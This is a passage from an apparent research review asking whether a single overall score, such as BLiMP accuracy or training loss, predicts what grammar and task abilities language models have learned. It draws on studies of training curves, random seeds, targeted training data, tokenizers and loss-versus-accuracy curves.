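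One BLiMP paradigm should expose the shortcut of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. It pairs sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear", and a model using the shortcut wrongly chooses "don't". While the model relies on the shortcut, its accuracy on this paradigm should drop below 50% as its accuracy on the simpler agreement paradigms rises. Accuracy on this paradigm should recover when the model starts making the verb agree with the subject.

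Bunzeck and Zarrieß found mirrored curves of this kind within subject-verb agreement, and in the smaller models some were almost perfect reflections of each other. They also found them in binding and in filler-gap sentences, where a question word stands for something missing later in the sentence ("I know what you ate"). The nearest-noun shortcut may explain the mirroring in agreement, but not in all of these cases. For a more general explanation, they turn to Choshen and colleagues' idea of features that help on some paradigms and hurt on others.

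Even accuracy on a single paradigm can hide opposite preferences. Michaelov and Arnett found that the models first preferred the singular for "be" but the plural for other verbs, because "admire" is more common than "admires". A paradigm that mixed "is" with "admires" could average out these two preferences. The performance vector is a list of such averages, so two models with the same 67 accuracies might still rely on different rules.

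### What a falling curve refutes

Models can follow a single path even if their performance on some phenomena falls during training, as long as the path bends in the same way for every model. Such declines are also compatible with the sufficiency claim if each overall score corresponds to only one performance vector.

Falling curves show that a model's overall score can rise even as it starts to fail things it used to get right. On a perfect Guttman scale, a model whose score rises only adds passes. In the agreement example, a model can pass "The athlete near the bikes is" early in training and fail it later, while gains elsewhere raise its overall score. A developer therefore can't assume that a checkpoint with a higher overall score is at least as good on every paradigm.

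A model can lose accuracy without losing a grammatical generalisation, however. A model that always prefers "is", for example, has no knowledge of agreement to lose. To show that a model had forgotten some grammar, researchers would need evidence beyond the curves that its early success did not come from a shortcut.

The sufficiency claim is harder to defend when accuracy on individual paradigms changes but the overall score does not. In the table, two different sets of accuracies have the same average of 50. Another index, such as the training step or the loss, might still distinguish the two phases.

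Suppose that during a plateau ten paradigms rise by 20 points and ten others fall by 20. The best single prediction for each paradigm lies halfway between its two values, so it misses both by 10 points. With accuracies around 70%, the ratio R of squared prediction errors to measurement noise would be about 15, but it should be about 1 if the sufficiency claim is true.

How much of this happens in real models is less clear. In the largest Pythia model, most improvement came in the first 4 to 5% of training, and the average for each phenomenon then stayed fairly level. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that stable averages often hide large changes in individual paradigms. But they don't report how many points the paradigms move while the average stays stable, and they found the opposing movements less pronounced in larger models. The evidence therefore weakens the sufficiency claim more for small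 models than for large ones.

A shared path also requires accuracy to rise and fall at the same overall score in every model, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The Pythia tokenizer splits some singular verbs, such as "admires", into two tokens but keeps the plural "admire" as one. Michaelov and Arnett found that the phases generally came later for these verbs and the fall in accuracy was smaller. A model whose tokenizer keeps "admires" whole would presumably go through the phases earlier. Two models with different tokenizers could then have the same overall score while their accuracy had dipped on different verbs.

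Pronouns may provide a real example. Bunzeck and Zarrieß report almost only stable and perfect curves for a paradigm that contrasts ordinary pronouns with reflexives. This appears to be the "she" and "herself" paradigm on which GPT2-tiny started well and then declined. If so, accuracy on the same paradigm fell in one model but held steady in nearly all the others, including some with similar overall scores. That is more direct evidence against a shared learning path than declines common to all models would be.

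### Three Pythias that end at 82%

The Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters all finish with an overall score of 82%. If the sufficiency claim is true, their accuracies should also match on each of the 67 paradigms, apart from measurement error and rounding in the overall score. Bunzeck and Zarrieß plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers. They report that the four largest Pythias have nearly the same number of curves of each type.

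This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. The fourth model, with 160 million parameters, finishes at 79%, so models with different overall scores can evidently have a similar mix of curves. Two models could also have the same number of declining curves on different paradigms. Curves of the same type can also differ in height, with one accuracy leveling off at 70% and another at 90%. The three Pythias therefore neither confirm nor refute the sufficiency claim until someone compares the accuracies themselves.

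The comparison would be quite precise, because all three models take the same 1,000 sentence pairs in each paradigm. If two models have similar accuracies but give different results on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about

√(0.10/1000) ≈ 1 percentage point

Gaps of more than 2 points on many paradigms would therefore count against the claim. If the three Pythias agreed, that would be reassuring, but only for models of one design, since all three trained on the same text.

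Variation between random seeds complicates the comparison. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of one model that differed only in seed had overall BLiMP scores up to 1.6 points apart, about eight times the sampling error. The ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters are a suitable baseline for this variation. If the 1-billion-parameter model differs from these runs no more than they differ from one another, there is no evidence that size affects anything beyond the overall score.

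### Noise and flawed test items

A defender of the one-dimensional claim could argue that many of the declines are noise or come from flawed test items. Every checkpoint is tested on the same sentence pairs, so sampling error can't explain a drop in accuracy, and the model must have changed its preference on some pairs. But the change may be trivial, because when the two sentences in a pair are almost equally probable, a slight adjustment of the parameters can reverse which one is more probable. Pairs built from the same template may all flip together. With only 19 checkpoints from one run, it is hard to tell such flips from learning.

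Comparing seeds partly supports this reply. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations, with three seeds each. It measured the gap between the best and worst seed on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. The median gap was 0.02, or roughly 1 percentage point, but a tenth of the gaps were 0.16 or more, roughly 8 points. Gaps tended to be larger on phenomena with lower accuracy. Bunzeck and Zarrieß saw the most scattered curves on BLiMP's hard phenomena, so some of those curves might look different with another seed.

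The swap in agreement is harder to dismiss because Michaelov and Arnett saw the same general pattern across seeds and model sizes, although it was less stable in the smaller models. Accuracies far below 50%, such as 30%, show that a model systematically prefers the ungrammatical sentences, because a model that guessed on 1,000 independent pairs would almost never score below 45%.

Flawed items are a more serious possibility. In a large corpus of British web pages, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so a model can pass many pronoun pairs from word frequency alone. Wrong labels are probably rare, since the human raters' majority vote closely matched the intended answers of Warstadt and colleagues. But people can agree on an answer that a model reaches by a shortcut, so their agreement doesn't show that a paradigm measures grammar. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence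 of Language Models* reports that extra training data can improve scores on some weak paradigms, but this doesn't show that they measure grammar either, since a model could learn to favour whichever pattern the new examples contained.

How strong this objection is depends on what the overall score is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict grammatical knowledge, it is fair to discard paradigms that models can pass without that knowledge, but if it is supposed to predict accuracy on BLiMP, flawed paradigms count like all the others. Flawed paradigms also contribute to the overall score, so removing them changes both the score and the set of results it is meant to predict.

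An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train several model designs with many random seeds each, save frequent checkpoints during the first thousand steps, and test them on sentence pairs with balanced word frequencies. They would record the difference in log-probability within each pair as well as the pass or fail, because the reversal of a strong preference matters more than a flipped near-tie. They would then plot the results for each paradigm against the overall score instead of the training step. Declines that vanish with balanced words would be artefacts of the test. If the remaining declines began at the same overall score in every model, they would be part of a common learning path, but if they began at different scores, the overall score would not be enough to predict which grammar a model has acquired.

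## Models with the same overall score and different grammar

Checkpoints from ordinary training runs can test the sufficiency claim only for models trained under similar conditions. A harder test is to deliberately change one thing about training and compare models whose overall scores are still nearly equal. If the claim is true, their scores should also match on each paradigm.

### Adding one construction to the training text

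In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. Their baseline model made 20 passes through 100 million tokens of web pages and scored below 50% on nine BLiMP paradigms. For each of the nine, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with documents written by a larger language model. These documents read like news, recipes or legal notices, but the larger model was told to include a sentence of the kind the paradigm tests. The million new tokens contained about 3,000 such sentences. They also trained a control model with synthetic text that targeted no construction.

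Accuracy rose on eight of the nine targeted paradigms, by 12 to 49 points. The largest gain was on a paradigm about the scope of "only", which pairs sentences like "Only the boys who Ann knows have ever sung" and "The boys who only Ann knows have ever sung". The table also includes paradigms on "there" in sentences with words like "every" and on fronted reflexives ("It's himself that Tom admired" against "It's himself that admired Tom"). Each model's overall score is the average of the 67 accuracies that Renduchintala and Bhatia list for it.

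| Text that replaced 1% of the corpus | Overall score | Scope of "only" | "There" | Fronted reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 74.8 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 37.2 |
| Untargeted synthetic text (control) | 74.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 | 44.7 |
| Scope of "only" | 76.1 | 69.4 | 19.5 | 39.5 |
| "There" | 76.5 | 45.4 | 51.8 | 42.8 |
| Fronted reflexives | 76.7 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 78.9 |
| Reflexives with a distracting noun | 76.4 | 34.9 | 14.9 | 50.8 |

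The last four models are within 0.6 points of one another overall. Yet the model trained on extra "there" sentences scores 37 points higher on "there" than the one in the last row. Any prediction from the overall score must therefore be wrong by at least 18 points for one of these two models, even though their performance vectors correlate at about 0.95.

Renduchintala and Bhatia also report a GPT-2 of the same size, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, that scores 80.1% overall and 57.8% on the scope of "only". Linear interpolation between this model and the baseline predicts about 30% on "only" for a model that scores 76.1% overall, but the model trained on extra "only" sentences scored 69.4%. On fronted reflexives, the same two models, both trained without targeted text, score 37.2% and 36.2%. Interpolation therefore predicts about 37% for any model between them, but the model trained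 with targeted text scored 78.9%. Llama-3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, scores 84.2% overall and 49.6% on fronted reflexives.

A gain of 48.5 points on one of the 67 paradigms adds only 0.7 points to the overall score. The nine targeted models average between 74.9% and 76.7%, so targeted text kept the overall score level or raised it slightly. Some of the rise came from untargeted paradigms. On a simpler paradigm about "only" and "ever", for example, the baseline scored 55% and all nine models scored between 74% and 98%. Scores fell on other paradigms.

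Renduchintala and Bhatia report one run for each condition, so chance could account for part of any gain. The baseline's 21% on the scope of "only" seems to have been low by chance, since the eight models trained on other constructions averaged 34%. Perhaps 35 of the 48.5 points are therefore due to the targeted sentences. But chance can't explain the overall pattern, because on all eight paradigms that improved, the model trained on the matching text had the highest accuracy of all eleven models.

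Far fewer examples sometimes worked too. About 30 sentences, or 0.01% of the corpus, raised accuracy on fronted reflexives from 37.2% to 72.3%, although the model saw each sentence 20 times. With the same number of examples, accuracy on "there" was 13.2%, below the baseline.

The paradigm that did not improve tests reflexives with a distracting noun, as in "The women who met Tom praised themselves", where the wrong version ends in "himself". The baseline scored 49.0%, and models trained with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of targeted text scored 46.1%, 49.6% and 46.0], so none did better than guessing. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun misleads the model, and that it would need many more examples. If frequency alone determined what a model learns, as in the original quantization model, 3,000 extra sentences should probably have helped at least a little.

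The added sentences followed the same templates as the test, so the accuracy gains may not reflect grammatical knowledge. They still count against the sufficiency claim, because that claim is about accuracies.

### Starting from logic or brackets

Models that look the same on aggregate measures can also differ because of what they learned before seeing any natural language. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained three models on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbols. One learned to produce the next step of a logical derivation, one learned languages made of matching brackets, and one learned operations such as sorting a list. They then discarded the parts of each network tied to the symbol vocabulary and trained all three models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained a fourth model only on the web pages. All four had 254 million parameters.

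All four models used the same tokenizer for the web pages, so their perplexities can be compared. Cheng and colleagues also tested them on 17 of the simple tasks that Liu and colleagues designed.

| First training | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and sets | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

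The model that began with logic and the one that began with brackets ended at the same perplexity to three decimal places, but their task scores differed by 7 points. Their BLiMP scores were also similar, as all four models reached about 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and stayed close together after that. Models trained on the same data usually have similar abilities when their losses are equal, so this pair would be an important exception.

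But the researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens only once. They also trained three seeds of each on 10 billion tokens, and used those to compare the models' internal representations, not their accuracy on the tasks. So we don't know how much the 7-point difference would shrink with another seed.

The tasks also vary widely in size. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model reached 80%. Of these, two have six questions each and one has only one. If every task counts equally in the average, that one question is worth almost 6 points. The best evidence for a real difference is in morphology, where the two tasks have 344 questions between them and the logic model scored at least 5.5 points higher than the next-best model.

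The two models with equal perplexity also acquired the tasks in different orders. Their orders correlated at 0.56, the lowest of the six pairs of models (the highest was 0.90). This is a rough estimate because it rests on only 15 tasks, but it would be surprising for two models that followed the same path to have the lowest correlation.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a related experiment that, unlike this one, used repeated seeds, with three per condition. It compares models that first learned a bracket language with models that did not. The bracket training raised the average score on a set of general language tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the models without it differed by only 0.5 points between seeds. Its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A model can therefore get reliably better at other tasks with no reliable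 change in its overall BLiMP score, although the gain on those tasks is much smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues report.

Fitting the training text well does not guarantee a good BLiMP score either. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), researchers altered how English uses function words such as "the" and "of", and trained models on each version. Models learned one altered version better than natural English, but models trained on a different version scored best on BLiMP.

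### Letters instead of word fragments

The tokenizer can also make a difference. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) tested two GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words, one with text split into word fragments and the other with text split into letters. Their overall BLiMP scores were 77.8% and 77.4%.

The researchers then gave each model a real word and a plausible invented one, such as "sending" and "monding", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. With frequent words, the letter model gave the real word a higher probability 98.7% of the time and the fragment model 35.6%, which is worse than guessing. With rare words, the figures were 97.3% and 79.1%.

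Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged the penalty over a word's tokens instead of adding it up. Suppose a fragment model treats "sending" as one token with a penalty of 10 and splits "monding" into three tokens with penalties of 12, 5 and 4. The invented word is far less probable, because its total penalty is 21, but its average is only 7, so the model fails. A letter model does not have this problem, since the invented words have as many letters as the real ones. The fragment model also scored above 90% on frequent words in plausible sentences, so it can evidently tell them from invented words in normal use.

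Even with that reservation, letter models and fragment models seem to learn in a different order. Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained three small models of each kind on 10 million words and tested them throughout training. The letter models learned to recognise words before they picked up grammar, while the fragment models improved at both together. During training, the rank correlation between accuracy on word recognition and accuracy on agreement between determiners and nouns was 0.99 for the largest fragment model and 0.52 for the largest letter model. This is evidence against a shared order for models with different tokenizers, at least when the order includes word recognition as well as grammar.

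The same tests separate two of the Pythia models that finish at about 82% on BLiMP. With frequent words, the 410-million-parameter model chooses the real word 81.9% of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model 87.5%. BLiMP scores can therefore level off while a closely related ability is still improving. This gap doesn't show that the models differ on grammar, because recognising words is not one of BLiMP's paradigms.

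### Perfect scores on familiar sentences

Researchers knew before 2022 that networks with equal scores could have learned different rules. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions. "The dog that doesn't bark does run" becomes "Does the dog that doesn't bark run?" because English moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front. A network that moves the first auxiliary instead would begin the question with "Doesn't". The training questions included no sentences of this kind, and both rules gave the right answer for all of them.

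Three older network designs all reached a median of 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences that separate the two rules, their medians were 64%, 17% and 1%. Copies of the first design trained with different random seeds scored from 17% to 90% on these sentences.

This happens with natural text as well as artificial sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar material. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

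Later work suggests that these copies had learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that copies using sentence structure and copies relying on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

Two studies of what pushes a network towards one rule concluded that transformers tend to learn rules based on word order. Another found that transformers can switch to the structural rule if training continues long after they have mastered familiar sentences. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), training on general text first can also push models towards the structural rule, and does so more readily if that text starts with speech to children.

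In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) traced much of the variation to the training sentences. They trained transformers to form questions and to copy statements, and varied only the statements. All 50 seeds failed to learn the structural rule when none of the statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, but most seeds learned it when all of the statements had one. Every model still scored 100% on familiar questions.

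With a mixture of statements, some runs settled on one of the rules and scored 0% or 100% on the sentences that separate them. Others kept switching between the rules while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed constant, so two checkpoints from one run could have the same score and use different grammar. The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised them; with 5 to 20, the models were unstable; and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on a rule.

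These experiments are weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than they first appear. The scores tie because they leave out the sentences on which the models differ. If the overall score gave equal weight to familiar and new sentences, a model with the word-order rule would get 50% and one with the structural rule 100%. BLiMP's overall score includes many difficult constructions, so it should detect some differences of this kind. The experiments are more relevant to abilities that the overall score doesn't measure. Qin and colleagues also used a vocabulary of only 72 tokens, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

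### Does ordinary text differ enough to matter?

A defender of the one-dimensional claim can reply that almost all of these experiments are artificial. Developers don't normally add thousands of sentences containing one rare construction to a small corpus, or train a model on brackets first. If large collections of ordinary text contain grammatical constructions in similar proportions, models trained on them may still follow the same path as they learn grammar. Choshen and colleagues found that the effect of changing the corpus shrank during training, which fits this reply.

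Models trained with the same design and corpus have very similar grammatical profiles. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) compares five newly trained models on BLiMP with an earlier team's models that had the same design and corpus. Only two phenomena differed by more than the spread between seeds, by 3.2 and 3.7 points. This comparison can't show how a different corpus would affect the profile.

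Renduchintala and Bhatia's targeted models also give some support to the view that learning is one-dimensional. The model trained with extra "there" sentences and the model matched to it on overall score are within 5 points of each other on 58 of the 67 paradigms. Without the "there" paradigm, they typically differ by 3.8 points (root mean square), compared with 4.4 points between the baseline and the control, neither of which had targeted text. So the extra sentences seem to have changed performance on one paradigm a great deal without completely changing what else the model learned.

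But even a typical difference of 4 points is too large for the strict claim, since sampling error would produce only about 1 point. The baseline and the control differ by just 0.2 points overall, but by 11 points on "there" and by 11 in the opposite direction on the simpler "only" paradigm. Some of this may be due to the random seed. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, the best and worst of three seeds typically differed by about 9 points on one phenomenon with an average accuracy of 75%.

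There are also ties between models that trained on ordinary text. The GPT-2 with 10 billion tokens scores 80.1% overall, and SmolLM2 135M, an open model of similar size that trained on far more web text, scores 80.0%. Renduchintala and Bhatia give their accuracies on four paradigms:

| Paradigm | GPT-2 124M | SmolLM2 135M |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "only" | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Fronted reflexives | 36.2 | 33.7 |
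| "There" | 23.2 | 33.5 |
| Islands with a clause as subject | 44.5 | 45.4 |

GPT-2 scores 14 points higher than SmolLM2 on "only", and SmolLM2 scores 10 points higher than GPT-2 on "there". Nobody had added sentences to the training text to produce these gaps. However, Renduchintala and Bhatia chose the four paradigms because models typically do badly on them, so these paradigms are probably among those on which two models differ most. The models also differ in both design and training text, and each comes from a single training run.

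The defence therefore works better for a looser claim. If models train on similar text, the overall score may predict accuracy on most paradigms to within a few points, but it can be off by 10 points or more on the rare constructions that models find hardest. How similar the text must be is an open question, and it matters in practice because developers train on specialised synthetic text. Cheng and colleagues note, for instance, that logic data is already common in the later stages of training. A good test would train models with several seeds on each of several large corpora not assembled with BLiMP in mind, then compare all 67 paradigm accuracies at equal overall scores.

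## Training loss as the single axis

Loss, like a grammar test score, could show how far a model has come in its training. Its clear advantage is that it can separate two stages that look the same in a test average, such as the PolyPythias models' early preference for "is" and their later habit of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. In the quantization model, too, a network's skills are inferred from its loss rather than from test scores.

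If training loss alone is enough to predict what a model has learned, two models with the same loss should have the same accuracy on every task. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it applies to grammar only indirectly.

### OPT models at equal perplexity

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same training text and tokenizer, so their perplexities on held-out text are comparable. The researchers tested checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt included two solved examples, and the option with the highest length-adjusted probability counted as the model's answer.

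When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the six model sizes largely overlapped. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their perplexities matched. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against computation or training tokens instead. For the same amount of computation, smaller models were more accurate than larger ones, except for the very smallest. For the same number of training tokens, larger models were more accurate.

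Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual tokens. If a token's perplexity had stopped changing in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training, it had usually stopped changing in the larger models too. They concluded that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order, and that perplexity is a composite measure of which ones they have learned. This is close to Choshen and colleagues' claim, with perplexity in place of the BLiMP score.

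They also found an exception by looking for text that small models predict better than large ones. They produced it by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model and generating text from what was left. Corrupting human text with random tokens had not worked, since larger models predicted even pure noise better. The generated texts were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." The smallest model's perplexity on them kept falling during training, while the larger models' perplexity eventually rose. Models with the same overall perplexity therefore don't make identical predictions, although showing this required a purpose-built method.

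The agreement on BIG-Bench holds mainly for accuracy averaged across tasks. Accuracy on single tasks fluctuated much more, and Xia and colleagues warn that averaging might hide important patterns. Because all six models were trained on the same corpus, the study also could not show what happens when the training text changes.

### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined the effect of training text, along with several other factors, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotted against each other, the two losses followed a curve of the form

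task loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on the general text and on the task. K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. The researchers then changed one aspect of training, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve or a new one.

| What changed | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
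|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 | Minor |
| Architecture | Transformers and Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

One group of models from another team did not fall on the curve for their corpus, possibly because they used the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted its curve slightly.

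The losses of four models with about 420 million parameters roughly indicate how large these effects are. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader one. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests physical common sense. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and MMLU of exam questions from many subjects. The last column also includes a harder version of ARC.

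| Model and corpus | General text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. Keeping the corpus and changing the architecture shifts average task loss by only 0.16 or 0.03. The C4 model does better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on the other tasks, so the difference between the two models is not just that one is behind the other on a common path.

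However, these averages exaggerate the contrast between corpus and architecture. MMLU alone contributes 0.62 of the 0.74, perhaps because educational pages contain more text that resembles exam questions. Without MMLU, the gap between the two Llama models shrinks to about 0.16, close to the 0.17 between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu. On ARC-Easy, Llama and Mamba differ by 0.46 even though they trained on the same text, nearly as much as the two Llamas differ (0.52). Some of that 0.46 may be chance, since pairs of slightly smaller models differ on ARC-Easy by 0.2 to 0.4 in both directions. Still, the conclusion that architecture hardly matters is safer for averages and whole curves than for one task in one pair of models.

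Task loss also differs from accuracy, so a smooth curve of this kind doesn't guarantee that models with equal loss get the same number of questions right. Mamba never did better than chance on the harder ARC questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tasks.

### Different recipes with the same text

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and plotted their accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks against loss. They chose settings such as the learning rate at random, and in some experiments the architecture too. For each task, models of different sizes and training lengths fell along one curve, though it was sometimes noisy. Transformers that rescale their internal values in different places, which affects how easy they are to train, also followed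 a common trend.

On some of the curves, accuracy fell over part of the range as loss improved. Lourie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models with equal loss have similar capabilities if they were trained on the same data. In their account, the data define a curve of capabilities, and the loss determines a model's position on it. A better architecture or better settings only reduce the compute needed to reach that position.

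Lourie and colleagues offer only modest evidence of their own for this, because most of their paper assumes the correspondence and cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues for it. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on the hardest of the six tasks, so agreement between them there would mean little. Lourie and colleagues also claim only that models with equal loss have a similar distribution of capabilities, which allows individual models to differ. In a hypothetical case, models at a loss of 3.0 might score anywhere from 46% to 54% on a task, whatever their architecture. Knowing the architecture would then not improve a prediction from loss, but the prediction could still be wrong by 4 points.

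Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, varied how models with 14 million to 600 million parameters reused a limited corpus. Some models trained on the same documents many times. Others trained on a mixture of the original documents and paraphrases written by a small language model, for instance as lists of questions and answers. The researchers compared loss on held-out documents with average accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag and two tests of reading comprehension. Both groups of models fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy.

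This result extends the correspondence a little, because paraphrasing changes the text a model reads. On average, question-and-answer versions of documents helped no more with answering questions than with predicting ordinary prose, although they might have been expected to. But the paraphrases came from the same documents, so the subject matter stayed much the same. The curve is also an average over tasks, which could hide differences on individual tasks.

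### One path for each corpus

If these results hold for individual tasks, the relation between loss and performance is

performance vector ≈ f_c(L)

where L is the loss and c is the training corpus. This is a weaker claim than the original one, which has a single function f for all models. The loss gives a model's position on a path, but the corpus determines which path it is on. A developer who changes the corpus has to measure the new path before the loss reveals anything precise about particular abilities.

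It isn't clear how much a corpus can change before it counts as a different one. Paraphrasing made no visible difference to the average curve, but Renduchintala and Bhatia changed the score on one BLiMP paradigm by more than 40 points by replacing 1% of the text. Earlier training also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained some models first on logic and others first on brackets, and the two groups reached equal perplexity but different task scores.

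The losses must also come from the same held-out text. On FineWeb-Edu text, the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.90 and the one trained on C4 has 3.29. On C4 text the order reverses, with losses of about 3.65 and 3.17. Averaged over five corpora, both models have a loss of 3.58, but a different selection of corpora would have put one of them ahead.

The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse which training corpus looks better for a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached a given accuracy at a higher loss, so RedPajama looked better. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models had the advantage.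 The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

Loss per token also does not allow a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used bits per byte instead, but Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that this is not entirely fair either.

### Scores that nobody could have predicted

The most cited evidence against loss as a guide to ability comes from the same 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues. They re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had used in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). That earlier work had found a dependable relation between loss and *average* performance, and had left the prediction of individual tasks for later. Lourie and colleagues looked at the tasks one at a time and asked whether performance followed a simple curve:

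performance = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the other 28, accuracy got worse as loss improved, changed direction, stayed near chance and then jumped, showed no trend, or improved with a lot of scatter.

This is compatible with the 2026 paper, which has two of the same authors, although the two seem to conflict. The earlier paper is about whether results from weak models can predict those of stronger ones, while the later one is about whether two models with the same loss perform alike. Models with the same loss can perform alike even when results from weaker models don't predict how they perform.

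On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model passes if it gives the right answer a lower penalty than every wrong one. The numbers below are invented.

| Loss on general text | Penalty for the right answer | Penalty for the best wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Fail |
| 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | Fail |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | Fail |
| 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Pass |

The first three results alone give no reason to expect a pass at 2.8. But if every model trained on this corpus goes through the same rows, every model passes once its loss reaches 2.8, regardless of its size or how long it trained. The pass is easier to predict from the penalties than from the results, because the gap between the penalties shrinks by 0.2 at each step.

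Xia and colleagues saw something similar in the OPT models. On six tasks where large models suddenly do well, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.1. Until then, the models had been giving higher probabilities to right and wrong options alike, and accuracy improved when those probabilities began to diverge. When tested at many checkpoints, the models improved fairly continuously on these tasks, and the curves for different model sizes stayed roughly aligned. The curve for a particular task was still difficult to predict.

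Loss could determine performance even with the jumps, declines and changes of direction that Lourie and colleagues found. The scatter they found is harder to reconcile with that claim, because models with nearly equal loss get different scores. Some of the scatter could come from small test sets or from pooling models trained on different corpora. Any scatter that remained among models trained on the same text would count directly against the claim.

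The shape of a curve also depends on details of the test and on the range of losses measured. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a curve that changed direction in one team's experiments and a clean one in another's. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. A curve measured with one version of a test may therefore not apply to another version, even for the same models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

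### After fine-tuning

Loss describes a model at the end of pretraining, its general training, but developers usually train models further before releasing them. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower pretraining loss leads to better results after further training. They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and kept everything else the same. They then fine-tuned the models by training them briefly on examples of particular tasks.

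In one group, each model had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. Three of these models had the following results before fine-tuning:

| Weight decay | Loss | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
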